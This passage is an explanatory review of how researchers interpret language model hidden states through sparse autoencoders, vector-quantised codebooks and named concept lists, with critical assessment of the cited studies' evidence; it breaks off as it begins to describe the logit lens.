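# Can large language model representations be read through shared codebooks of interpretable concepts?

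## What is a shared codebook of concepts?

A large language model turns text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and uses them to predict the next word. People can't tell what these numbers mean by looking at them. A codebook is a finite list of vectors or named concepts that researchers use to try to describe what the numbers represent. They can then describe a state of the model with a few entries, such as "Chinese text" or "chess terms", instead of several thousand decimals. The codebook is shared if the same list works for several layers of a model, several human languages or several models. Researchers mostly build these lists with sparse autoencoders, which rely on a few ideas about how models store information.

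### Hidden states, and why single neurons are hard to read

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each layer reads from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its result to it. A hidden state, also called an activation or representation, is the model's vector for one token at one layer. Its length varies by model, ranging from 2,048 to 5,120 numbers across the seven open models used in *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026).

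Reading those numbers one at a time is unlikely to work for the residual stream. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could multiply such vectors by an arbitrary invertible matrix, undo the change in the weights that read them, and have an identical model in which every coordinate means something else. Neurons, the coordinates inside a layer to which the network applies a non-linear function one by one, are better candidates for natural units. Some neurons in image models do track a single thing, such as a curve, but this seems to be rare in large language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, depending on context. Such a neuron is called polysemantic.

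Elhage and colleagues proposed an explanation they call superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own. A feature here is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, though they admit that a satisfactory definition is hard to give. To show that superposition can happen, they trained very small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

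Superposition is plausible at scale because the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions *n*, even though only *n* directions can be at exact right angles. Since the angles are not exact, features interfere with one another, and each active feature looks a little like several others being faintly active. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

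*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses a colour example to show how sparsity, the condition that only a few features are active at once, makes stored information recoverable. Suppose a network has two dimensions in which to store three colours. It places them evenly around a circle, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). A dark red, with one third of full red and no green or blue, lands on the point (1/3, 0). A salmon pink, with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, lands on the same point, so nobody can tell the two apart from the point alone. But if at most two of the three colours are ever present together, the salmon cannot occur, and each point corresponds to exactly one combination of colours.

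### Concepts as directions

In the colour example each colour is a direction, and a mixture is a weighted sum of directions. The linear representation hypothesis extends this to language models. It holds that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of hidden states, so that a hidden state *h* is approximately

$$h \approx x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots + x_n w_n,$$

where each *w* is the direction of one concept, each *x* is the strength with which that concept is present, and nearly all the *x* are zero. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". Elhage and colleagues also offer an argument from design. Networks consist largely of linear operations, and a later layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction.

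There are good reasons to treat this hypothesis as only a working assumption. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) points out that a plain sum has no order. If a network stores the sequence 2, 1, 7 as the sum of one vector per number, it stores 2, 7, 1 in exactly the same way, yet small networks learn to reverse such sequences without error. The hypothesis can be kept by treating "2 in first place" as a concept of its own, but this multiplies the number of concepts, and the list no longer shows that "2 in first place" and "2 in third place" are related. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also note that some interpretable features have a more complicated shape than a single direction, so a codebook of directions may split these features into pieces or miss them.

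### The sparse autoencoder

If hidden states are sparse sums of directions, and nobody knows the directions in advance, one can try to learn them from a large collection of hidden states. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does this. It rewrites a hidden state as a few active entries and then rebuilds the state from those entries alone. In the TopK version, which Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, take as their building block, the rebuilt state is

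$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{lat}})\big)+b.$$

The encoder subtracts a constant vector *b* from the hidden state *x* and multiplies the result by the matrix *W*<sub>enc</sub>, which has one row for each entry in the list. This gives every entry a score. The encoder adds an offset to each score, and the ReLU function sets negative scores to zero. TopK then keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the others to zero. Each entry also has a column in the decoder matrix *W*<sub>dec</sub>, which is a direction with as many components as the hidden state. The decoder multiplies the columns of the entries TopK kept by their scores, sums them, and adds *b* back.

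Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between *x* and its rebuilt version, divided by the squared length of *x*. A small extra term in the training objective discourages dead entries, which never fire. Training does not assign meanings to entries, so people look for an entry's meaning afterwards by examining the texts on which it fires. Ognev and colleagues use 32,768 entries and keep 128 per hidden state. Other SAEs replace TopK with a threshold for each entry (JumpReLU), so the number of active entries varies from token to token.

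The usual score for a reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1-\frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i-\hat{x}_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i-\bar{x}\rVert^2},$$

where the sums run over many hidden states and *x̄* is their average. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Answering with the average state every time scores 0, and a really bad reconstruction can fall below that. For a sense of typical values, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports measurements on published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. At layer 6, an SAE with about 16,000 entries reaches an FVE of about 0.77 with 38 entries active on average. A second one with 76 active reaches 0.81. Twice as many entries per state buy four more points, and close to a fifth of the variation is still missing.

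FVE cannot show whether the missing part matters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) stress in *Gemma Scope 2* that the score does not account for how the error affects the model's later computation, so they also put the rebuilt state back into the running model and measure how much worse its predictions become. They add that the field has no consensus on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

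The list of directions that an SAE learns is called a dictionary. It represents each hidden state as a weighted combination of entries, whereas a codebook in the narrow sense, usually built by vector quantisation, assigns each state to a single entry. A codebook with 32,768 entries can distinguish at most 32,768 kinds of hidden state. A dictionary of the same size that combines only two entries per state has about 537 million possible pairs, even ignoring the weights, and real SAEs combine many more than two. A dictionary can therefore approximate a hidden state far more closely, but its user has to interpret a hundred weighted entries instead of a single codebook entry.

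### Steering

A good reconstruction leaves open whether the model makes any use of a particular entry. The most common way to find out is steering. The researcher takes the entry's direction *d*, adds a multiple of it to the hidden state while the model is running,

$$h' = h + \alpha d,$$

and watches how the output changes. A positive *α* strengthens the entry and a negative one suppresses it.

The Qwen Team describes a Qwen3 model that was prompted in English but switched to Chinese partway through its answer. The team ranked the SAE's entries by how strongly they fired on that answer and found a strongly active one, number 6159, that corresponds to Chinese text. Suppressing it removed the Chinese and kept the intended English reply. In another case, the team strengthened an entry for classical Chinese while the model continued a modern story, and the continuation shifted to a classical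 literary style. These are selected examples, so they don't show how many other entries would work as well. Steering also shows the effect of artificially changing an entry's strength, which is a little different from what the entry does in normal operation.

### What "shared" can mean

Researchers use the word for at least four different arrangements, and a result about one of them is often no evidence for another.

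Several layers of one model can share an entry. Normally each layer gets its own SAE with its own numbered entries, but a crosscoder learns one set of entries from the hidden states of several layers. McDougall and colleagues trained crosscoders on four layers at a time, spread from 25% to 85% of the way through the model.

An entry can be shared across human languages if it fires on the same idea in each. Researchers don't need a special construction for this, because a single model reads all the languages. They only have to check whether an entry is shared. Ognev and colleagues found one evaluative entry that responds to the same concept in both languages they probed.

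To share entries across models, each model needs its own encoder and decoder around the common list, because the models' hidden states may have different lengths (1,152 numbers for one of the models in Ognev and colleagues' set and 2,048 for the other three). Researchers also have to line up the texts, because the models may cut the same sentence into different tokens.

Finally, several studies can use the same list of concept names without common vectors. A researcher first lists the concepts, then collects example texts for each and looks for a matching direction in every model separately. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) note in *Atlas-Alignment* that such methods can find only concepts that somebody thought to list.

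Suppose two models share a list, and entry 500 fires in both. One could make three claims about this, each stronger than the last. The weakest is that the models use the same entry number on the same text. When SAEs are trained separately, their numbering is arbitrary, so entries with the same number have no connection. Joint training can make the numbers agree, but the agreement may be partly a product of the training method. Ognev and colleagues, for instance, make all their models use one common selection of entries during training, so agreement is stronger evidence when each model later selects entries on its own.

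A further claim is that the entry means the same thing in both models, so that a label written after reading one model's examples also describes the other's. A third claim is that the entry has the same effect in both models, so that adding its direction changes both outputs in the same way. Two models could each have an entry that fires on French text, but the entry might affect the language of the answer in only one of them. Ognev and colleagues write that "semantic transfer does not imply functional equivalence." The older universality hypothesis, that separately trained models learn the same features, bears on all three claims.

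### What it costs to start again with every model

The practical reason for wanting a shared codebook is that the current approach takes a lot of work, which has to be repeated for each new model. For *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team trained two SAEs for every layer of seven models. The models have 272 layers in total, so there are 544 SAEs, with about 37 million entries, each belonging to one layer of one model. To label an entry automatically, one collects the passages on which it fires most strongly and has another language model describe what they have in common. Labeling the whole suite would mean doing this about 37 million times and then checking the labels.

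Google DeepMind has trained two suites of SAEs. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) presented the first, which covered the Gemma 2 models with more than 400 SAEs and over 30 million entries, according to VentureBeat's *DeepMind's Gemma Scope peers under the hood of large language models*. Lieberum and colleagues wrote that the high cost of such suites limits research outside industry. When Gemma 3 replaced Gemma 2, McDougall and colleagues trained a new suite for five model sizes, each in a base and a chat version, with SAEs at three places in every layer. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports that the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs, so it is unclear who will pay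 for the next suite.

Even a single model family can need more than one suite of SAEs. *Qwen-Scope* covers the base versions of the Qwen3 models, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents another suite for the instruction-tuned versions, which people talk to. For each new model and layer, somebody has to train the SAE, describe its entries and validate the descriptions, which typically means processing billions of tokens. Puri and colleagues call this repeated work a "transparency tax". Findings also do not transfer automatically between models. Knowing that entry 6159 stands for Chinese text in one Qwen3 model does not help with a Gemma model, where the search has to start over.

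The SAEs for chat models in McDougall and colleagues' work are a partial exception. The researchers fine-tuned them from the SAEs of the corresponding base models instead of training them from scratch, relying on earlier results that most entries carry over from a base model to its own chat version. No such starting point is available for SAEs of unrelated models.

A shared dictionary can reduce the number of labels needed, but it does not by itself reduce the number of parameters to train. The one that Ognev and colleagues built for four models needs 32,768 labels, compared with 131,072 for four dedicated SAEs of the same width. This saving is only as large as the share of labels that hold in all four models. The shared dictionary has 478 million trainable parameters, as many as the four SAEs combined.

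## How can hidden states be sorted into a finite set of codes?

The simplest codebook describes each hidden state with a single entry. Two recent methods of this kind build codebooks of 400 entries with vector quantisation, which engineers have used to compress signals since at least the 1980s. One person could read through a codebook of that size in a day, while the SAE of Ognev and colleagues has 32,768 entries.

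### Vector quantisation step by step

A vector quantiser holds a list of code vectors *e*, each with as many components as the states it has to sort. It computes the squared distance from a state *z* to every code and picks the nearest one:

$$j^*=\arg\min_j \lVert z-e_j\rVert^2.$$

Suppose the state is (0.9, 0.2) and the codes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The squared distances are 0.05, 1.45 and 3.65, so the quantiser replaces the state with the nearest code, (1, 0). This loses the 0.2 and the difference between 0.9 and 1. A rather different state, such as (1.1, −0.3), gets the same code. A sparse dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) could keep both weights and rebuild the first state exactly.

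Training has to find good codes. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, and Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, both use a moving average. For each code they keep a running count *n* of the states assigned to it and a running sum *m* of those states. After each batch of data they update both and divide:

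$$n_j \leftarrow \lambda n_j+(1-\lambda)c_j,\qquad m_j \leftarrow \lambda m_j+(1-\lambda)s_j,\qquad e_j=\frac{m_j}{n_j}.$$

Here *c* is the number of states in the batch assigned to code *j*, *s* is their sum, and λ is 0.99. Suppose the code (1, 0) has a running count of 10, and a new batch assigns it ten states whose average is (0.9, 0.2). The code moves a hundredth of the way towards that average, to (0.999, 0.002), so a single unusual batch has little effect on it. This is close to k-means, a standard clustering method that alternates between assigning points to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points.

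The main addition to k-means is a pair of small networks, an encoder that adjusts each hidden state before it is assigned to a code and a decoder that tries to rebuild the state from that code. The reconstruction error trains both networks, but gradients cannot pass through the step that picks the nearest code. The usual solution, the straight-through estimator, passes the gradient back to the encoder as if that step had not happened. A second term in the training objective, the commitment loss, penalises the encoder for outputs far from their codes.

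A code that starts far from all the data is never the nearest code to any state, so it is never updated and stays unused. To avoid this, Yu and colleagues spread out the initial codes by starting with the encoder output farthest from the average and repeatedly adding the one farthest from all those already chosen. During training, they move any code that has gone more than 100 steps without a state to one of the outputs that the current codes fit worst. Garg and colleagues start from k-means centres and assign each state at random to one of its five nearest codes, favouring nearer ones, so that codes other than the nearest also receive updates. Usage remains uneven. In one of Garg and colleagues' settings, the 400 codes were about as varied in use as 139 equally frequent ones would be. Doubling the number of codes to 800 raised that figure only to 168.

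### Codes inside the model

An earlier paper, *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023), made the codes part of the model by inserting codebooks, usually of 10,000 codes each, into trained transformers. The codebooks were placed after the attention heads, which move information between tokens, or after the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Each codebook finds the *k* codes most similar in direction to the vector it receives and passes on only their sum.

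The codes in this sum have no weights. With *k* = 2, the state (0.9, 0.2) from the example would become (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), which records that both directions are present but not how much of each. This sum is also farther from the original state than (1, 0) alone. Codes take far fewer bits than a hidden state. One code out of 10,000 carries 14 bits and eight codes carry 91, whereas a vector of 1,024 numbers at 16-bit precision takes up 16,384.

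Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model to work with its codebooks. Their largest model had 24 layers and 410 million parameters. Fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles without codebooks, it predicted the next token correctly 50.5% of the time. With codebooks on every attention head and eight codes per head (*k* = 8), its accuracy was 46.7%, about the same as that of a fine-tuned model with 160 million parameters. When the researchers froze the model and trained only the codes, accuracy dropped to 31.2%, so eight codes per head leave out much of the information the original model uses. Because fine-tuning changes the model to suit the codes, findings about the fine-tuned model may not hold for the original.

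There is good evidence that codes causally affect the reshaped model's predictions. In one experiment, a four-layer transformer learned number sequences generated by an artificial machine with 100 states. Codes identified the machine's current state with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. Swapping in the code for another state shifted the model's predictions towards what would follow that state. However, in the version used for this test, which had one code at every attention head and feed-forward block, only 63.7% of the transitions generated were legal, compared with 96.8% for the original model.

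Tamkin and colleagues also steered the Wikipedia model with codes they had picked by hand based on topic. According to a simple word-based classifier, the share of generated texts about football rose from 7.5% to 47.5% when they activated one football code in each relevant codebook, and to 95% when they replaced all eight codes. They compared the interpretability of the codes with that of single neurons, as SAEs for language models only appeared in the same year.

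### Predicting a higher layer through codes

Garg and colleagues train the codes without changing the model. Their method assigns a code to each word at a lower layer and trains a decoder to predict the hidden states four layers higher. The residual stream carries many features unchanged from one layer to the next, so separate codebooks for each layer would list the same features repeatedly. Predicting from a single set of codes is meant to merge these duplicates.

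The decoder receives the lower-layer states from before quantisation as well as the codes. It could predict the higher layer well even if the codes carried very little information, so a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that the codes are informative. Garg and colleagues also tried a decoder that receives only the codes. With that decoder, the codes resembled one another more in eight of nine settings and did worse on the faithfulness test in seven of nine.

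That test is meant to check whether a code matters for the task. The researchers used four models, all small and old by current standards. BERT and RoBERTa, which read text but do not generate it, had been fine-tuned for the tasks, while LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B worked from a prompt. The tasks were judging movie reviews positive or negative (ERASER), detecting toxic comments (Jigsaw) and sorting news into four topics (AG News). For each text, the researchers found the word with the most influence on the model's prediction, looked up its code *v* and removed that direction from the vector *h* representing the whole text:

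$$h_{\perp}=h-\frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v.$$

For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from (0.9, 0.2) leaves (0, 0.2). The researchers then measured how much worse a small classifier trained on the intact vectors did at the task when given the altered ones. A large drop in performance means information about the task lies along the removed direction. It does not show that the language model uses this information, since the classifier is a separate network.

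The cross-layer codes caused the largest drop in accuracy in five of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Hierarchical clustering, which builds groups by repeatedly merging the most similar ones, did so in three, a single-layer version of the same quantiser in two, and two kinds of SAE in one each. The cross-layer codes caused a larger drop than the single-layer version in nine of the 12, but in three of these the difference was less than half a percentage point. The size of the drop varied widely. Accuracy fell from 87.8% to 5.9% for RoBERTa on movie reviews, but only from 89.0% to 87.6% for LLaMA on news. Guessing would give 50% on the reviews, so the 5.9% means that removing the direction pushed most of them onto the wrong side of the classifier's boundary, rather than only erasing information.

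As a control, Garg and colleagues also removed a code that belongs to other words. For RoBERTa on movie reviews, this left accuracy at 62.0%, so the effect of the right code was fairly specific. The effect was much less specific on news, where accuracy fell from 72.8% to 9.9% with the right code removed and to 28.6% with another one removed, so about 70% of the drop came from removing any code at all. Removing a random direction left accuracy at 68.8%. The codes in that setting have an average cosine similarity of 0.91, so they nearly all point the same way, and removing one takes out much of what they have in common. Removing the right code still did more damage than removing another in eight of the nine settings they checked.

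They also asked four language models to rate how well each method's concepts explained a prediction, on a scale of 1 (poor), 2 (fair) and 3 (good). The cross-layer codes averaged 1.89, the single-layer codes 1.82, the cross-layer SAE 1.80 and clustering 1.68, all below "fair". By the paper's definition, its headline figure of 66.7% is the share of head-to-head comparisons between two methods' average ratings that the cross-layer codes won, although the paper describes it as how often the judges ranked its concepts first. The judges agreed well about toxic comments but poorly about news.

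The human study is more encouraging, though small. Fourteen people looked at word clouds for 19 movie-review sentences, without seeing the sentences, and guessed whether the model had classified each one as positive or negative. Their guesses matched the model's classifications 78% of the time with the cross-layer codes and 54% with clustering, compared with 50% expected by chance. They also agreed with one another much more when using the codes than when using clustering. Since everyone judged the same 19 sentences, the gap in accuracy amounts to only four or five sentences. The study did not include an SAE.

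### Codes for frozen hidden states

The same four researchers, with Yu as first author, later simplified the design. Vector Quantized Latent Concepts (VQLC) learns 400 codes for the last layer of a frozen model and uses them to reconstruct that layer's states. After training, each concept's vector is the average of the encoder outputs assigned to its code. People interpret a concept by looking at its most frequent words. For instance, one concept in Qwen's codebook for news groups "Everton", "Arsenal" and "Chelsea".

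VQLC was developed partly because hierarchical clustering needs a lot of memory. Hierarchical clustering compares every pair of tokens, so its memory use grows with the square of their number. On hidden states from Qwen, it needed 229 GB for 200,000 tokens and failed on larger sets. VQLC handled 500,000 tokens in about nine minutes with 2.5 GB. K-means was slightly faster, at seven minutes, but used 17.5 GB, though it can also process data in small batches, which would reduce its memory use.

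The models and datasets are the same as in the cross-layer work, but the faithfulness test comes closer to measuring a concept's causal role. Yu and colleagues remove the concept's direction from the state that drives the model's answer and measure how much the model's confidence changes. VQLC produced the largest change in 7 of the 12 settings, including 5 of the 6 with the two generative models. For LLaMA on toxic comments, the change was 0.123 with VQLC, compared with 0.080 for hierarchical clustering and 0.050 for k-means. Other margins were tiny, such as 0.168 against 0.167 for Qwen on the same dataset. With BERT and RoBERTa, k-means produced the largest change in 4 of the 6 settings.

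This test also has a technical weakness. The researchers average encoder outputs to get a direction, then remove that direction from the original hidden state. This makes sense only to the extent that the encoder leaves directions roughly unchanged. They designed the encoder to stay close to the original space, which helps. However, they compare VQLC only with the directions found by other methods. They don't run the control that removes another word's code, so it is hard to know how much of each change is specific to the concept.

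Three language models ranked the concepts on 50 examples per setting. VQLC had the best average rank in eight of the 12 settings, hierarchical clustering in three and k-means in one. K-means was well ahead in that one setting, LLaMA on news, with an average rank of 1.19 to VQLC's 2.08, although the judges agreed least there. There was no human study this time. The results favour VQLC over clustering as a practical tool, mostly because it needs few computing resources and is rarely much worse. They are weaker evidence that its concepts are better.

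### Were the comparisons with sparse autoencoders fair?

In Garg and colleagues' test, SAEs barely affected the generative models, whose accuracy fell by less than 2% in every case. The researchers suggest that SAEs split a concept across many entries, but the way they trained the SAEs could also explain the result. They used hidden states from 9,000 to 16,000 training examples per dataset, while the SAEs had between 24,576 and 65,536 entries. Published SAEs usually learn from billions of tokens. A second SAE design gave similar results except for Qwen on toxic comments, where accuracy fell by 16.4%, but the researchers trained it on the same small datasets.

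The removal step may also matter. For an SAE, this step removed the encoder directions of the ten strongest entries, which can differ from the decoder directions that those entries add to the rebuilt state. Codes and cluster centres are averages of hidden states, so they include whatever all the states share, whereas these SAEs begin by subtracting an average state. Removing a code can therefore take away a large common component that removing SAE entries leaves in place.

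Yu and colleagues' comparison is fairer on training because they used published SAEs, from *Qwen-Scope* for Qwen3.5-2B and from *Gemma Scope 2* for Gemma-3-4B. However, their main comparison turns the SAE into something like a clustering method. It assigns each token only to its strongest entry and uses the average hidden state of the tokens assigned to each entry as the concept. In an appendix, they also use the SAE more normally, setting its five strongest entries to zero and decoding the result. The changes in confidence were as follows.

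| Model and dataset | VQLC | SAE, average state for the strongest entry | SAE, five entries set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, news | 0.444 | 0.338 | 0.207 |
| Qwen, toxic comments | 0.304 | 0.093 | 0.327 |
| Qwen, movie reviews | 0.296 | 0.058 | 0.062 |
| Gemma, news | 0.180 | 0.021 | 0.229 |
| Gemma, toxic comments | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.024 |
| Gemma, movie reviews | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.013 |

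VQLC beats the converted SAE in all six rows, but zeroing entries directly beats VQLC in two of them. Even there the results are mixed, since for Qwen on toxic comments VQLC changed the predicted label in 57% of cases and the SAE in 28%. Decoding also adds the SAE's reconstruction error, which could inflate the SAE's numbers. On balance, one VQLC code seems to hold more of the information that decides a classification than a handful of SAE entries do. This is roughly what one would expect of a code that stands for the whole state, and it does not make the code a better description of what the state contains.

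### What one code per token keeps and loses

The advantage is that there is very little to interpret. In an example from Garg and colleagues, a model wrongly classified a review as negative, although the review praised an actor's "decent imitation" of Brando. The relevant code groups words such as "fake", "parody" and "ripped", which suggests at a glance that the model treated imitation as a fault.

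Giving each state a single code loses information when the state carries several concepts. For RoBERTa, the word "entertainment" gets code 137 in a negative review and code 73 in a positive one. The codes separate the two judgements but don't show that both states belong to the same word. A dictionary could in principle give the two states one entry in common and one that differs. With single codes, every combination of concepts needs its own code, so twenty topics, two judgements and five languages would take 200 codes, while a dictionary could represent them with 27 directions.

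Product quantisation represents many combinations with few stored codes by cutting each vector into segments and giving each segment its own small codebook. With *N* codes for each of *S* segments, it can express *N*<sup>*S*</sup> combinations. The Intern-NCP Team's *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) applies this to averages over several neighbouring tokens in an 8.9-billion-parameter model, which learns to predict the next "concept" as well as the next token. The team built these codes into the model from the start of training to make it learn faster, and the report doesn't offer a way to read an existing model. Each segment is just a block of coordinates, so there is no particular reason to expect its codes to match concepts people would recognise.

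None of these codebooks is shared between models. Garg and colleagues trained a new one for each pairing of model and dataset, as did Yu and colleagues. The cross-layer method doesn't share a codebook between its two layers either, because it assigns codes only to the lower layer's states. The codes also partly reflect the task. In Garg and colleagues' two-class datasets, 60% to 76% of the words under a typical code came from texts of the same class, compared with 50% for random assignment. A codebook learned from movie reviews would probably be little help in reading the same model's states on legal or medical text, let alone another model's.

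## Can a ready-made list of human words or concepts serve as the codebook?

Vector quantisation learns the codes first, and people work out their meanings afterwards. Researchers can instead start with a list of names, such as the words in a dictionary, and look for each one inside the model. They can then compare any two models by name, however different their hidden states are. But a model may represent things that aren't on the list. It is also easy to find a name that fits loosely, so the results depend heavily on how strictly researchers score the fit.

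### Scoring clusters against labelled examples

Bau, Zhou and colleagues took this approach to image models in *Network Dissection* (2017). They had a collection of images in which people had marked the pixels showing each of about 1,200 concepts, such as dogs, grass or stripes. For each unit of a network, they took the set of pixels *M* on which it responded most strongly and compared it with the set *L* showing a given concept:

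$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|M\cap L|}{|M\cup L|}.$$

Suppose a unit responds on 100 pixels, 200 pixels show dogs, and 50 pixels are in both sets. The score is 50/250, or 0.2. The researchers named a unit after its best-scoring concept if the score was above 0.04 and left it unnamed otherwise. They could then count, say, the dog detectors in two networks with different designs.

ConceptX, which Alam, Dalvi and colleagues introduced in 2022, applied a similar idea to language models by clustering hidden states and checking the clusters against labels such as parts of speech. Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, did this for models of program code. They ran 30,000 code snippets through three models and sorted the hidden states at each layer into 350 clusters with k-means. A parser, a program that analyses the structure of code, gave each token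 a syntactic role, such as access modifier or comparison operator. A cluster *C* matches a role *H* if tokens with that role make up a large enough share of the cluster:

$$\frac{|C\cap H|}{|C|}\ge\theta.$$

A cluster with 92 numbers and 8 variable names would match "number" at a 90% threshold but would match nothing at 95%. In CodeBERT, one of the three models, 328 of the 350 clusters matched a role at 90%, and 314 matched one at 95%.

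These match rates are high partly because the rule divides only by cluster size. A cluster of 20 variable names matches "identifier" perfectly even if the data contain 100,000 other identifiers, whereas its *Network Dissection* score would be close to zero. Many clusters can therefore get the same broad name. The 328 matched clusters cover only 36 roles, about nine clusters per role, and half of the parser's roles match no cluster.

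The 22 clusters that match nothing may be noise, or they may group tokens by a property the parser doesn't label. The fit also changes with training. After Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT to predict the parser's own roles, 55 roles had a matching cluster, up from 36. After they fine-tuned it to recognise programming languages, 55 clusters matched nothing. They inspected some of these clusters by hand and report that the clusters often capture patterns common to several languages, which a list of syntactic roles would miss.

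Sharma and colleagues therefore made a second list, for what code does. Students labelled 500 clusters by hand, and a language model then proposed labels on a larger scale. The researchers merged 1,724 raw labels into 43 tags and published the annotated clusters as a dataset called CoCoNet. One cluster groups the functions "abs", "max", "floor" and "pow" as mathematical operations, while 21 clusters fell under "Unclear Behavioral Role". The 25 most common tags account for the vast majority of clusters in all three models, which the researchers take as a sign of strong conceptual convergence. However, an annotator choosing from 43 tags would produce a lot of overlap between almost any three code models. The result shows that the tags are broad enough to describe all three, but is weak evidence that the models divide up code in the same way.

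The names can still be useful to people. For example, the symbol "<" may be a comparison, a bracket around a type or part of the opening tag of a PHP script. A method that only highlights important tokens does not show which of these the model treated it as. In a user study on recognising programming languages, adding the clusters to such highlights improved the researchers' measure of explainability by 37 percentage points.

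### Comparing dictionary entries with an ontology

An ontology formally describes a domain by listing its classes and the relations between them. O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025), in *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAE entries reflect such classes. They used a public set of ontologies about academic conferences. Several of these define their own version of the same class, such as "Author", and a reference list gives 174 pairs of corresponding classes. The researchers turned each class into a short text, ran it through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which entries fired in published SAEs with about 16,000 entries each. If the entries track concepts, corresponding classes should activate more similar sets of entries than non-corresponding classes do.

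With English texts alone, the correlation between similarity and true correspondence was 0.09 for brief descriptions. The researchers machine-translated each text into French, kept only the entries that fired on both versions and averaged their strengths. This raised the correlation to 0.39, and doing the same with Chinese raised it to 0.33. For longer descriptions, the correlation was 0.18 with English alone, 0.20 with French added and 0.35 with Chinese added. Removing entries that respond to only one language seems to leave more of the meaning, although French hardly helped with the longer texts. Even the best correlation, 0.39, is modest and accounts for about 15% of the variation.

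The labels of the remaining entries are a bigger problem for using the ontology as a list of names. For one version of "Author", three entries remained after the comparison of English and Chinese. Their existing labels describe the token "Sant", numerical outputs and the token "N", none of which relates to authors. The labels could be wrong, or a human class might correspond to a pattern across several entries rather than to any single one. In the second case, the ontology would be useful for testing how well a dictionary captures meaning, but it wouldn't provide names for the dictionary's entries.

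### Building concepts out of words

WordNet, a database of word meanings, groups words into sets of synonyms. Its multilingual version puts "car", "automobile" and the Spanish "coche" in one set, so the set could serve as a codebook entry for any model and many languages. A language model has an output vector for each token, which it compares with the final hidden state to score that token as the next one. Averaging the output vectors of all the words in a set gives a direction for the concept in that model.

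Using a list of words as the codebook works only for words that are single tokens, and for most models these are less than 1% of the words in WordNet. Averaging the tokens within a word would lose their order. Gemma 2 splits the English "admit" into "ad" and "mit", and the Spanish "mitad" ("half") into "mit" and "ad", so both words would have the same average.

Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, keep the order by representing a word as a sequence of token vectors. Mathematicians call such a sequence a frame if none of its vectors is a combination of the others. To compare a word *A* that has *k*<sub>A</sub> tokens with a word *B* that has *k*<sub>B</sub>, they match the first token with the first, the second with the second and so on:

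$$\rho(A,B)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k_A k_B}}\sum_{j=1}^{\min(k_A,k_B)} a_j^{\top} M\, b_j.$$

The matrix *M* rescales the space so that unrelated concepts are roughly at right angles. Comparing "admit" and "mitad" token by token matches "ad" with "mit" and then "mit" with "ad", so the two words no longer look identical. A concept is the frame that lies closest on average to the frames of all its words. The researchers built more than 100,000 concepts this way for models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi 3 families. The models share the concept names, but each has its own vectors for them.

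The evidence that models use these concepts is thin. Over 99% of words form proper frames, but a few vectors in a space of several thousand dimensions almost always do. Valois and colleagues also found that words correlate positively with their own concept, while random frames don't. However, each word is part of the average that defines its concept. Even four unrelated vectors, equal in length and at right angles to each other, would each have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with their average. A more convincing test would leave a word out when building the concept, then compare that word with it.

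They also used the concepts to guide text. At each step, they took the model's *k* most likely next tokens and picked the one that best matched a chosen concept. When they used the direction from "man" to "woman", the output of Llama 3.1 70B moved towards that concept, and a larger *k* moved it further. But they measured this with the same correlation that the procedure maximises. Unlike steering, choosing among tokens doesn't change the model's internal computation, so the test cannot show whether the model relies on the concept.

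### Reading a state through the model's own vocabulary

Every language model comes with a list of names, its vocabulary of roughly 50,000 to 300,000 tokens. In 2020 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist proposed using this list to read the layers in between, a method now known as the logit lens. The last step of a model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix *W*, which has one row for each token, to get a score (logit) for every token. The logit lens applies the same step to a hidden state *h* from an earlier layer:

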